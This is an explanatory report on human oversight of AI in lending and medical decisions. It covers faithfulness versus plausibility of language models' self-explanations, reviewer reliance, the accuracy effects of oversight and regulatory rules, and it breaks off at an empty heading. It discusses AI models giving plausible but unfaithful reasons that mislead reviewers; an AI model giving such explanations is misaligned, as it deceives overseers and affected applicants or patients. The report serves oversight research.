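# Human oversight of high-stakes decisions when AI models explain their own outputs

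## How models explain their outputs and what a human reviewer is for

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches what an AI system produces and can step in before the output does harm. Hospitals, banks and public agencies use it where mistakes can be serious. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce risk, and judges it by whether harms become rarer and less severe. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now give reasons for an output in fluent prose, which the overseer can read before deciding whether to accept it.

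In one invented case, a bank's model reads a loan application and recommends refusal on the stated grounds that the applicant's debt payments already take 45 per cent of monthly income. A loan officer must approve, change or reject the recommendation. In another, a hospital's model reads a CT scan of a patient's head and suggests an acute subdural haemorrhage, which is fresh bleeding under the brain's outer membrane. Its stated reason is a bright crescent along the inside of the skull. A radiologist must sign the report. The loan officer and the radiologist are the reviewers. Each has a recommendation and a reason, but does not yet know whether the recommendation is right or whether the reason played any part in producing it.

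### Three ways a reason reaches the reviewer

In the simplest arrangement, a language model explains its own answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls this a self-explanation and describes several forms. A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before its answer, so the loan officer would see the debt calculations. The model can also name the words in the file that mattered most, or state a counterfactual, a change to the case that would have changed the answer ("with payments below 35 per cent of income, approve").

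These explanations are all generated text, and nothing in how a model generates text guarantees that they report the computation behind the answer. Agarwal and colleagues argue that training instead pushes the text towards sounding human. Models learn from trillions of fragments of human writing, and later training rewards responses that human raters find coherent. One advantage of a chain of thought is that the answer can depend on steps the model has already written, but Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, regard it as unclear whether it does.

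The bank might instead use an ordinary statistical model that turns income, debts and payment history into a probability of default. An attribution method then scores how much each input contributed to that probability. The best-known such method, SHAP, calculates the scores using a rule from game theory. A language model then writes up the scores as a paragraph for the loan officer. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) surveys this arrangement. In one of its examples, a doctor receives a note that a patient with normal blood pressure is likely to develop hypertension because of high cholesterol, family history, age and weight. The scores may misrepresent how the statistical model works, and the language model may then misreport the scores, for instance by omitting an awkward input or adding a cause that isn't in them. Bilal and colleagues also warn that a small change in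 the input can alter an attribution considerably without changing the prediction.

The reviewer may instead see only the scores, without a written explanation. A loan officer might get a bar chart with one bar per input, and a radiologist a heat map laid over the scan. The reviewer then has to work out how the parts connect, which takes effort and some knowledge of what the scores mean. But if "postcode" has a high score, the chart shows it, while a written explanation can leave it out.

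"Narrative explanation" covers the prose in both of the arrangements that use a language model. The difference between them matters when reading the evidence, because a language model's write-up of scores from another source can be checked against those scores, but there is no such reference when a model explains its own output.

### Faithfulness and plausibility, trust and reliance

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two easily confused qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it.

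If the bank's model recommended refusal mainly because of the applicant's postcode, the sentence about debt payments is plausible but unfaithful. The loan officer checks the debt figure, finds it correct, and confirms the refusal. Suppose also that the hospital's model relied on signs that the image came from the emergency department's scanner, where bleeds are common. An explanation that stated this would be faithful, though a radiologist would find it absurd as a medical reason. It would still be very useful, because it would give the radiologist grounds for setting the proposal aside.

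Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, and give the example of a judge who believes that the stated reasons for a reoffending score are the real ones. They also argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because raters who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses something, and they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead.

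Faithfulness also differs from soundness, since a model can accurately report a bad reason. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu's warning against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer. An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would find the punctuation odd, reject those outputs and make better decisions, even though the highlighting doesn't reflect how the model worked. So an experiment in which reviewers do better with explanations shows only that the explanations are useful.

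The second pair, trust and reliance, concerns the reviewer. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. Reliance is what the reviewer does with the recommendation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, point out that people may trust a system highly without assessing its advice, and may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. A loan officer with forty files waiting can think poorly of the model and still accept nearly everything it recommends, while a radiologist can praise the tool in a survey and then go by their own reading of every scan. According to Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, the wish to save time, lighten the workload or avoid risk also shapes reliance. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot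 replace a count of what reviewers decide.

Over-reliance means following a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance means following the right ones and overriding the wrong ones. Reliance is hard to measure because a person can agree with advice without relying on it, as when a loan officer has already decided to refuse a loan before reading the recommendation to refuse. Raees and Papangelis set out eight combinations, depending on whether the person's first opinion, the advice and the final decision were each right or wrong. One family of measures, which they trace to Schemmer and colleagues, uses only the four combinations in which either the first opinion or the advice was right, but not both. These measures record how often people switch to correct advice and how often they keep a correct opinion despite wrong advice. This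 requires asking for a decision before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. Twenty of the 22 also used lay participants, so the experiments are weaker evidence about loan officers and radiologists than their number suggests.

### What the reviewer, the auditor and the affected person need to see

"Transparency" means different things to people with different jobs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight to find patterns that can lead to retraining, and compliance oversight to enforce rules and contracts.

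The reviewer needs cues about the specific case before the decision takes effect. Gaube and colleagues write that for the review to work, the relevant information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. A valid confidence estimate, or a notice that the model was trained on few scans from this kind of machine, may help the radiologist more than a paragraph about anatomy.

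An auditor checks whether the system works acceptably as a whole, so one explanation is of little use. The auditor needs records of inputs, outputs, overrides and later outcomes across thousands of cases. Those records could show that refusals cluster in certain postcodes, even if every refusal came with a sensible explanation about debt.

The loan applicant, by contrast, needs to know that a model played a part in the decision, which facts counted, whether those facts are correct, and what would change the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people are not always aware of a model's involvement. The law entitles applicants to some of this information. An unfaithful explanation can do further harm by misleading the applicant about what to change. If the stated reason is debt but the model relied on the applicant's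 address, the applicant may spend a year paying off debt, apply again from the same address, and be refused again.

### When a signature amounts to control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed a philosophical account of it, meant to apply well beyond weapons. They begin by observing that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on has a causal role but very little control.

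Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look for a better account in the work of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see every reason to go out and help a stranger but still be unable to go, because the process behind their actions does not respond to those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this process to include machines and derive two necessary conditions.

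The tracking condition requires the decision-making system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. Whether a system meets it depends on what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. One example is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error but turned out to be detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The scan model that relies on the type of scanner fails in the same way. It may be right about most emergency patients, but it would still propose a haemorrhage for some of them if they had no bleeding.

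The reasons can be those of designers or lawmakers as well as the reviewer's, and they can be bad ones. A lender who deliberately uses a model to shut out a neighbourhood may have full control of it and bear the blame that goes with that control. Which reasons are relevant in a given setting is a moral question, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the condition can still disagree about whether a system meets it.

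Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in that case meets the condition, which leaves a responsibility gap. A similar gap could arise in a hospital if the vendor's engineers know that the model does badly on scans from older machines, but the radiologist who signs the report has never heard of the problem. A fluent explanation can make this worse if it leaves the radiologist feeling well informed.

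Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the individual overseer and name four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient for effective oversight:

- Causal power: the person can change the outcome. A loan officer whose overrides head office routinely ignores has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including the risk and the action that would reduce it.
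- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does work so dull that attention drifts.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. A bonus for files closed per day pulls the other way.

They argue that moral responsibility consists of the first three, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) provides some support for the link to responsibility. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

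In Sterz and colleagues' overview of aids and obstacles to oversight, making a system understandable helps with only one condition, epistemic access. A better explanation of debt ratios doesn't give a loan officer more authority or time. Its benefit can also be reduced by automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, which Sterz and colleagues expect to be strongest when a system is usually right. Even accountability measures can weaken oversight. An officer who has to file a report for every override but not for acceptances may let a recommendation stand despite doubting it.

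### The arithmetic of oversight

The EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a person formally makes but that in effect follow the machine's output. A reviewer who accepts every output does not improve accuracy. How much does a reviewer who sometimes objects improve it?

Let *a* be the share of the model's recommendations that are right. The reviewer overrides a share *w* of the wrong ones and a share *r* of the right ones. When the reviewer overrides a wrong answer, the replacement is correct with probability *k*. Assume that overriding a right answer always yields a wrong one. The model alone scores *a*. With the reviewer, the right answers that survive make up *a*(1 − *r*) of all cases, and the repaired ones add (1 − *a*)*wk*. The difference the reviewer makes is therefore

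(1 − *a*)*wk* − *ar*

Take a reviewer who overrides half of the wrong recommendations (*w* = 0.5), replaces them correctly 60 per cent of the time (*k* = 0.6), and overrides one right recommendation in twenty (*r* = 0.05). Over 10,000 cases:

| | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 2,000 | 500 |
| Of these, overridden | 1,000 | 250 |
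| Of these, corrected | 600 | 150 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 400 | 475 |
| Reviewer's net effect | +200 (2 points) | −325 (−3.25 points) |

The same reviewer improves the weaker model's results but makes the stronger model's worse. The reviewer breaks even when *wk*/*r* equals *a*/(1 − *a*), which for these numbers happens at a model accuracy of about 86 per cent. A loan can only be approved or refused, so overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one. This makes *k* equal to 1 and raises the break-even accuracy to about 91 per cent. A scan allows many diagnoses, so *k* is lower because a radiologist who rightly rejects one diagnosis may still choose another wrong one.

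A reviewer can be worth keeping even when the result is negative, because the formula weights all errors equally, and a missed bleed is much worse than an unnecessary second scan. With the 95 per cent model, this reviewer is worth having if the errors they correct are on average a little over three times as harmful as the errors they introduce. The formula also leaves out unfairness, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats as a second thing for overseers to detect, besides inaccuracy. And *w* and *r* will probably change as the model improves, for the reason Sterz and colleagues give about reliable systems.

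If an added explanation is simply persuasive and halves both override rates, the reviewer's effect also halves, to +1 point with the weaker model and about −1.6 with the stronger. Scaling *w* and *r* by the same factor cannot turn a harmful reviewer into a helpful one, and halving them only moves the result closer to what the model would score alone. If a stern warning instead adds ten percentage points to both rates, the reviewer of the 80 per cent model goes from adding 2 points to subtracting 4.8, because most of the extra overrides reject recommendations that were right.

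An explanation helps when it moves the two rates apart. If *w* rises to 0.7 and *r* falls to 0.02, the reviewer adds 6.8 points to the weaker model and 0.2 points to the stronger one, from which they previously took away 3.25. The overall acceptance rate barely changes. With the stronger model it rises from about 93 to 95 per cent, and a manager watching only that figure might conclude that the reviewer had become slightly more compliant.

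*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if a model is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 per cent, depending on which recommendations they reject. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss caused by following the model too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart. An explanation that reads equally well whether the model is right or wrong can help reduce the loss from following it too often or too rarely. To help a loan officer or radiologist tell cases apart, an explanation has to include information that differs between sound and mistaken recommendations.

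## What health and finance rules expect explanations to do

Rules on medical software and lending often require an explanation. These rules are based on the assumption that the recipient, whether a doctor, a bank's risk team or a refused applicant, can use the information they receive. Researchers can test this assumption, but the rules seldom require such tests.

### The basis for a medical recommendation

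In 2016, the US 21st Century Cures Act excluded some software that advises doctors from the legal definition of a medical device, so this software can go on sale without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, a product must meet four criteria. It may not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as records, test results and guidelines, and it must support a professional's decision rather than direct it. Under the fourth criterion, which concerns explanation, the maker must intend the software to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the recommendation.

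The model that analyzes head scans fails the first criterion, so it remains a device no matter how good its explanations are. The exemption matters for software that analyzes text, such as a language model that suggests a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms and laboratory results.

The FDA (2026) explained how it reads the criteria in guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. For the fourth criterion, it recommends that makers state the intended use, name the inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and show the patient information relevant to the recommendation, including any missing data. In one of its examples, an acceptable product lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease by matching the patient's record to practice guidelines, and shows how the patient fits the criteria for each treatment, so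 a doctor can check the result against the guideline. Another product, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, does not qualify, although it was trained on 100,000 cases, partly because doctors cannot see which variables most influenced its suggestions.

If the maker of the mammogram product added a list of those variables, the doctor would have no guideline to check it against. The FDA wants the variables that actually influenced the output, which amounts to asking for a faithful list, but it does not ask makers for evidence that the list is faithful. It also does not routinely ask whether doctors can use the information. Developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but such a test could show that doctors understand the screen without measuring how many wrong recommendations they reject. The guidance is also non-binding, and makers may meet the criterion in other ways.

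The FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software required more detail than the revised version. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought some of the 2022 conditions had no basis in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the earlier disclosure requirements almost impossible to meet and read the new text as accepting less detail. Makers can now summarise their general approach and put the most decision-relevant information first. A busy doctor is more likely to read a short explanation, but a short explanation also gives the maker, or a language model, more freedom to leave out inputs that might make the doctor question the recommendation.

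### Single answers and urgent decisions

The FDA discusses automation bias under the fourth criterion and divides it into errors of commission, where a doctor follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a doctor fails to act because no prompt appeared. It expects the bias to grow in emergencies, when there is too little time to weigh other information. The only source it cites for this is a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings, published long before software could generate written justifications for its own advice.

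Lawyers disagreed about how the January text affects software for urgent decisions. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reported that the FDA had removed its discussion of automation bias and urgency, which would let more products escape regulation. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* said that software for time-critical decisions remains a regulated device. The FDA's wording supports AGG. The agency moved the discussion from the third criterion to the fourth, where it states that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not qualify because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. A tool that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape enforcement, but not if it predicts an event within 24 hours, and an alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device.

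Hospitals can still use such software when it is regulated as a device, but the FDA oversees the product itself instead of relying on the doctor to review each recommendation. For urgent decisions, then, the agency accepts that an explanation is a poor safeguard if nobody has time to read it. It does not apply the same reasoning to routine decisions, although a doctor with a full waiting room can also lack time.

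The FDA has become more lenient about software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment rather than a list of options. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the agency now says it will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one.

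Under this policy, the developer may decide whether there is a reasonable alternative before the doctor sees the screen, even though that is one of the main things the doctor should be checking. With a ranked list, the doctor can at least ask why the second antibiotic came second, but a single answer with a fluent justification gives them nothing to compare it with.

### Reasons for a refused loan

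Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a credit application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, either in the refusal notice or on request. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

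So the law requires little detail, but the factors listed must be the ones that drove the decision. A letter that cites a correct debt figure breaks the rule if the decision was actually based on the applicant's postcode. A bank that let a language model write its refusal letters would need some way to know that the stated reasons were the actual ones.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had applied this rule to AI in two circulars. In 2022, it said that a lender cannot avoid the rule by claiming that its algorithm is too complex to explain. In 2023, it warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on a sample form when it was not the true one. The bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, on 12 May 2025, adding that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2023 circular, and America's Credit Unions'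 *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* mentions the 2022 one. The Act and the regulation still require lenders to give reasons, and the NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

Some states and campaigners want the rules to require more. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that a Colorado law taking effect on 1 January 2027 will make banks disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. Customers can benefit from this without understanding the model, because they know whether their own income figure is right. The right to correct data is less useful against discrimination. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) covers a Federal Reserve warning that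 rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. "Rental history" might be the true reason for a refusal, but a single applicant could not tell from it that such refusals fall mostly on one group.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Inside the bank, the people who must understand a model are mostly specialists. On 17 April 2026, three US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It keeps "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts who are independent of the model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Under the guidance, interpretability measures are one way to examine a model's design. Banks should also compare the model's outputs with what later happened, which requires no explanation.

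A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose their own controls for them. When a statistical model scores a loan applicant and a language model writes up the scores, the guidance covers the statistical model but not the write-up the loan officer reads. Even for the statistical model, it sets no enforceable standard, although regulators can still act on unsafe practices or broken laws.

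The agencies had promised a request for information about the excluded systems. In June, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) still described regulators as silent. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, acted on its own and gave its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of what it calls "super intelligence", including in credit decisions. The framework has sections on human-in-the-loop controls, testing and independent challenge. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that it does not deal with models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

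In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) ask whether existing explanation techniques can satisfy supervisors. Besides unfaithful, unstable and misleadingly plausible explanations, they warn that an explanation may not hold for other cases and that there is no agreed standard for judging whether one is correct. They also doubt that language models' explanations of their own outputs are faithful. They note the irony that complex models in important uses are rated high-risk and scrutinised more strictly, so supervisors demand the most explanation where it is hardest to provide. Models bought from other companies add to the difficulty. In a UK survey they cite, half of the financial firms only partly understood the AI they used.

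Under one proposal, supervisors might allow a bank to use a model that falls somewhat short on explanation if it clearly outperforms simpler ones and the bank adds safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, monitoring of outputs, automatic cut-offs and human oversight. The first three can work without anyone understanding a particular output. But if the overseer needs an explanation to judge the model's advice, human oversight cannot make up for a missing explanation unless the overseer has other evidence, such as the applicant's bank statements.

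Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC as acting comptroller until February 2025, argues in *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI* that regulators should ask whether a bank can see enough of the process to diagnose and fix a failure, rather than whether it understands the model. He compares a conventional model to a mechanical watch, which someone can open to find the broken part. Language models can't be inspected that way. The main technique he proposes is to break a task into fixed prompts that compliance staff write. For a suspicious payment, separate prompts would summarise the transaction, mark each warning sign true or false, list missing customer information, propose innocent and criminal explanations, and only then recommend whether to file a report.

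Many of these intermediate outputs are easy to check. A reviewer can compare the summary with the transaction, or look up the name on the sanctions list. But in response to one prompt, the model gives a risk score and its five main drivers with percentage weights. Those percentages are again a self-explanation, and the reviewer has nothing to compare them with. Hsu concedes that displayed reasoning can be unfaithful and that chains of prompts can be brittle. The bank also has to discover a failure before it can trace it, which is hard when a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay and an unreported laundered payment looks like any other. The proposal is more useful for repairing systems than for helping the person deciding today's case.

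### European rights and duties

In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. As SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that the customer was entitled to a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied", from which she could understand which of her data the company used and how. Disclosing the algorithm or a record of every computational step would not meet this requirement. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

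The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, which rules out an invented but readable account. The person must also be able to understand it, which rules out source code. SmarterArticles doubts that the right achieves much in practice and points to German research arguing that popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong. The ruling does have this limit. A person who learns that the company used an old address can contest the decision, but a faithful explanation may still describe a bad prediction.

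The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties towards the reviewer. Article 13 requires makers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 86 gives people adversely affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers credit scoring but not most diagnostic software.

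All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. These would apply from December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is meant to keep overseers aware of automation bias, but a loan officer can pass a course on it and still approve recommendations without checking them. The article doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch, and makers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance.

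### The assumption behind the rules

| Rule | Who must understand | What they must understand | Check on whether they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | The treating professional | The basis for a recommendation | Usability testing in some cases |
| US credit law | The refused applicant | The main factors behind the refusal | None; regulators and courts can check the reasons' accuracy |
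| SR 26-2 | The bank's independent experts | The model's design and limits | Validation of the model, not of the loan officer's use of it |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The overseer and their organisation | The system's limits and output | No required count of errors caught |
| C-203/22 | The person assessed | Which data counted, and how | A court or data protection authority, after a complaint |

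The FDA's criterion and Article 14, the two rules that concern the reviewer directly, both assume that someone who can read the basis for a recommendation can judge the recommendation. This is plausible when the basis is a guideline and a set of test results, because the doctor can look at both, but much less so when the basis is a paragraph that the model wrote.

Regulators still have good reasons to require explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that supervisors cannot hold a firm to account for outputs that nobody can explain, and that discrimination or underpriced risk may then go unnoticed. A duty to explain also makes developers record their data and test results, and can push them towards a simpler model where one would work as well. Applicants need reasons so that they can correct false entries. Even if explanations help reviewers only a little, reviewers would not necessarily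 do better without them. Most of these arguments, though, concern auditors, developers and applicants, and would hold even if explanations never helped a loan officer or a doctor catch an error.

Evidence against the assumption could come from tests on models or from experiments with reviewers, such as the European Commission's experiment with bank staff. If a model's stated reasons do not help an observer predict what it will do when the case changes, they do not describe the actual basis for its recommendation. In experiments with reviewers, the simplest unfavourable result would be that people who see explanations reject no more of the wrong recommendations than those who see only the recommendation, or reject more of them only by also rejecting more of the right ones. It would be more damaging if reviewers could repeat the stated basis accurately and still approved the errors, because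 clearer writing would not help them.

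## Theory: how explanations change what people believe and check

An explanation can make a reviewer believe a recommendation more and change how hard the reviewer looks for mistakes. Psychologists studied both effects between people long before language models could explain their outputs. Their theories make different predictions about how a loan officer or radiologist would respond to a model's explanation, and some of these predictions are encouraging.

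### What makes a reason satisfying

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect one or two causes, not all of them. In Miller's example, "faulty seals" sounds like a better explanation for the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger than "there was oxygen in the atmosphere", although the oxygen was certainly there and the seals were only the likely cause. Oxygen is present at every launch, so it doesn't explain why this one failed.

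A reason that explains one such contrast may not explain others. The bright crescent on the head scan explains why the model proposed a subdural haemorrhage rather than an epidural one, which is usually lens-shaped. It doesn't establish that the brightness is blood rather than a scanner artefact. The sentence about debt payments may explain why the model recommended refusing the loan rather than approving it, but not why it didn't recommend a smaller one. A reviewer who is satisfied with the reason may not notice that it doesn't answer the question that matters.

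People also like simple explanations. In an experiment that Miller describes, Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who had gained weight and was tired and nauseous. Participants preferred pregnancy as an explanation to a combination of three unrelated causes. That could be good reasoning, since one cause is usually more likely than three unrelated ones occurring together. Lombrozo therefore gave participants a choice between a single disease and a combination of diseases, told them how common each disease was, and chose the figures so that the combination was more probable. Participants still leaned towards the single disease unless the combination was much more probable. The preference weakened when Lombrozo stated the probability of the combination outright.

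This predicts that a doctor reading a model's reasons will be more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis with one cause than a correct one with two, even if both explanations are equally well written. Displaying the combined probability should reduce this difference.

Thinking about explanations can also make a claim seem more likely. Miller reports that Preston and Epley gave people a little-known claim from psychology, then asked one group to list things it could explain and another to list things that could explain it. Both groups judged the claim more probable than people who had listed nothing. They came up with the explanations themselves, so a reviewer who only reads an AI model's explanation may respond differently.

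In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) gave laypeople written scenarios about loans, diagnoses and other automated decisions, with six styles of explanation. The contrastive styles were not generally the ones people preferred or understood best, which is a reason not to make every explanation contrastive. These results are based on ratings, which are better evidence of how plausible people find an explanation than of how much they rely on the AI.

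### The feeling of understanding

People tend to think they can explain how things work in more depth than they can. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that their participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zip or a can opener. Participants then wrote a step-by-step account of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found the illusion in experts as well as novices.

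An AI system that gives explanations on demand could make this worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily look up with a search engine or an AI, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. A loan officer who has read three clear sentences about debt might then feel able to explain how the model reached its recommendation.

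A bank could easily test this by asking officers to rate their understanding of a refusal, write down how the model used the file to reach it, and then rate themselves again. Officers could also predict what the model would recommend if the applicant earned 10 per cent more. If the theory is right, their ratings will fall after they write the explanation, and their predictions will be worse than their first ratings suggested. But the bank benefits only if the officers then catch more wrong recommendations, and a drop in self-rated understanding doesn't guarantee that.

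*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* explains the illusion differently. People who ask "how does this work?" often want to know how to operate the thing, so when researchers ask about a device's mechanism, people may rate their ability to use it instead. An officer who knows the software well could make the same mistake. If this account is right, a more precise question would reduce some of the overconfidence without a writing exercise.

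### People's accounts of their own decisions

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings and explain their choice. The pairs were identical. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position. When the researchers asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied it had mattered.

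In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Memorising related pairs, such as "ocean–moon" for the answer "Tide", doubled the share who gave the target answer from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why they gave their answers, the students said things like "My mother uses Tide".

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their decisions and instead report causes that seem plausible. Their most telling evidence is a study in which students read a scene from a novel, with or without certain passages. The passages made no measurable difference to the emotional impact the students reported, yet students who had read them said the passages had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read them predicted almost the same effect, so the readers' reports contained little that an outsider couldn't have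 guessed.

If this is right, people report the cause of a decision accurately when it is also an obvious one. An officer who refuses a loan because of the applicant's debt will say so, but an officer swayed by the applicant's address may also cite the debt. Whether language models do the same has to be tested on the models, because evidence about human introspection can't establish how a model produces text. If someone who has seen only the application, and not the model's output, can write the same explanation as the model, its wording alone gives the reviewer no reason to think it describes the model's process.

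The theory also predicts that many reviewers will deny that the explanation influenced them, even if a randomised comparison shows that it did. Researchers therefore need to compare decisions made with and without explanations, and can't rely on asking reviewers what influenced them.

People can sometimes explain their own decisions accurately. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some participants might have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies didn't show people could never report accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused knowing a decision process with knowing what caused it. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies comparing people's accounts of how they weighed options with what their choices revealed. Accuracy varied a lot,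 but participants were often highly accurate, and more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. By contrast, *People confabulate with high confidence* describes choice-blindness experiments in which people pick the more attractive of two faces, then justify choosing the other one after the experimenters swap them. A loan officer's account of weighing income against debt may well be more reliable than their account of how an unnoticed cue affected them.

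### Empty reasons and contested arguments

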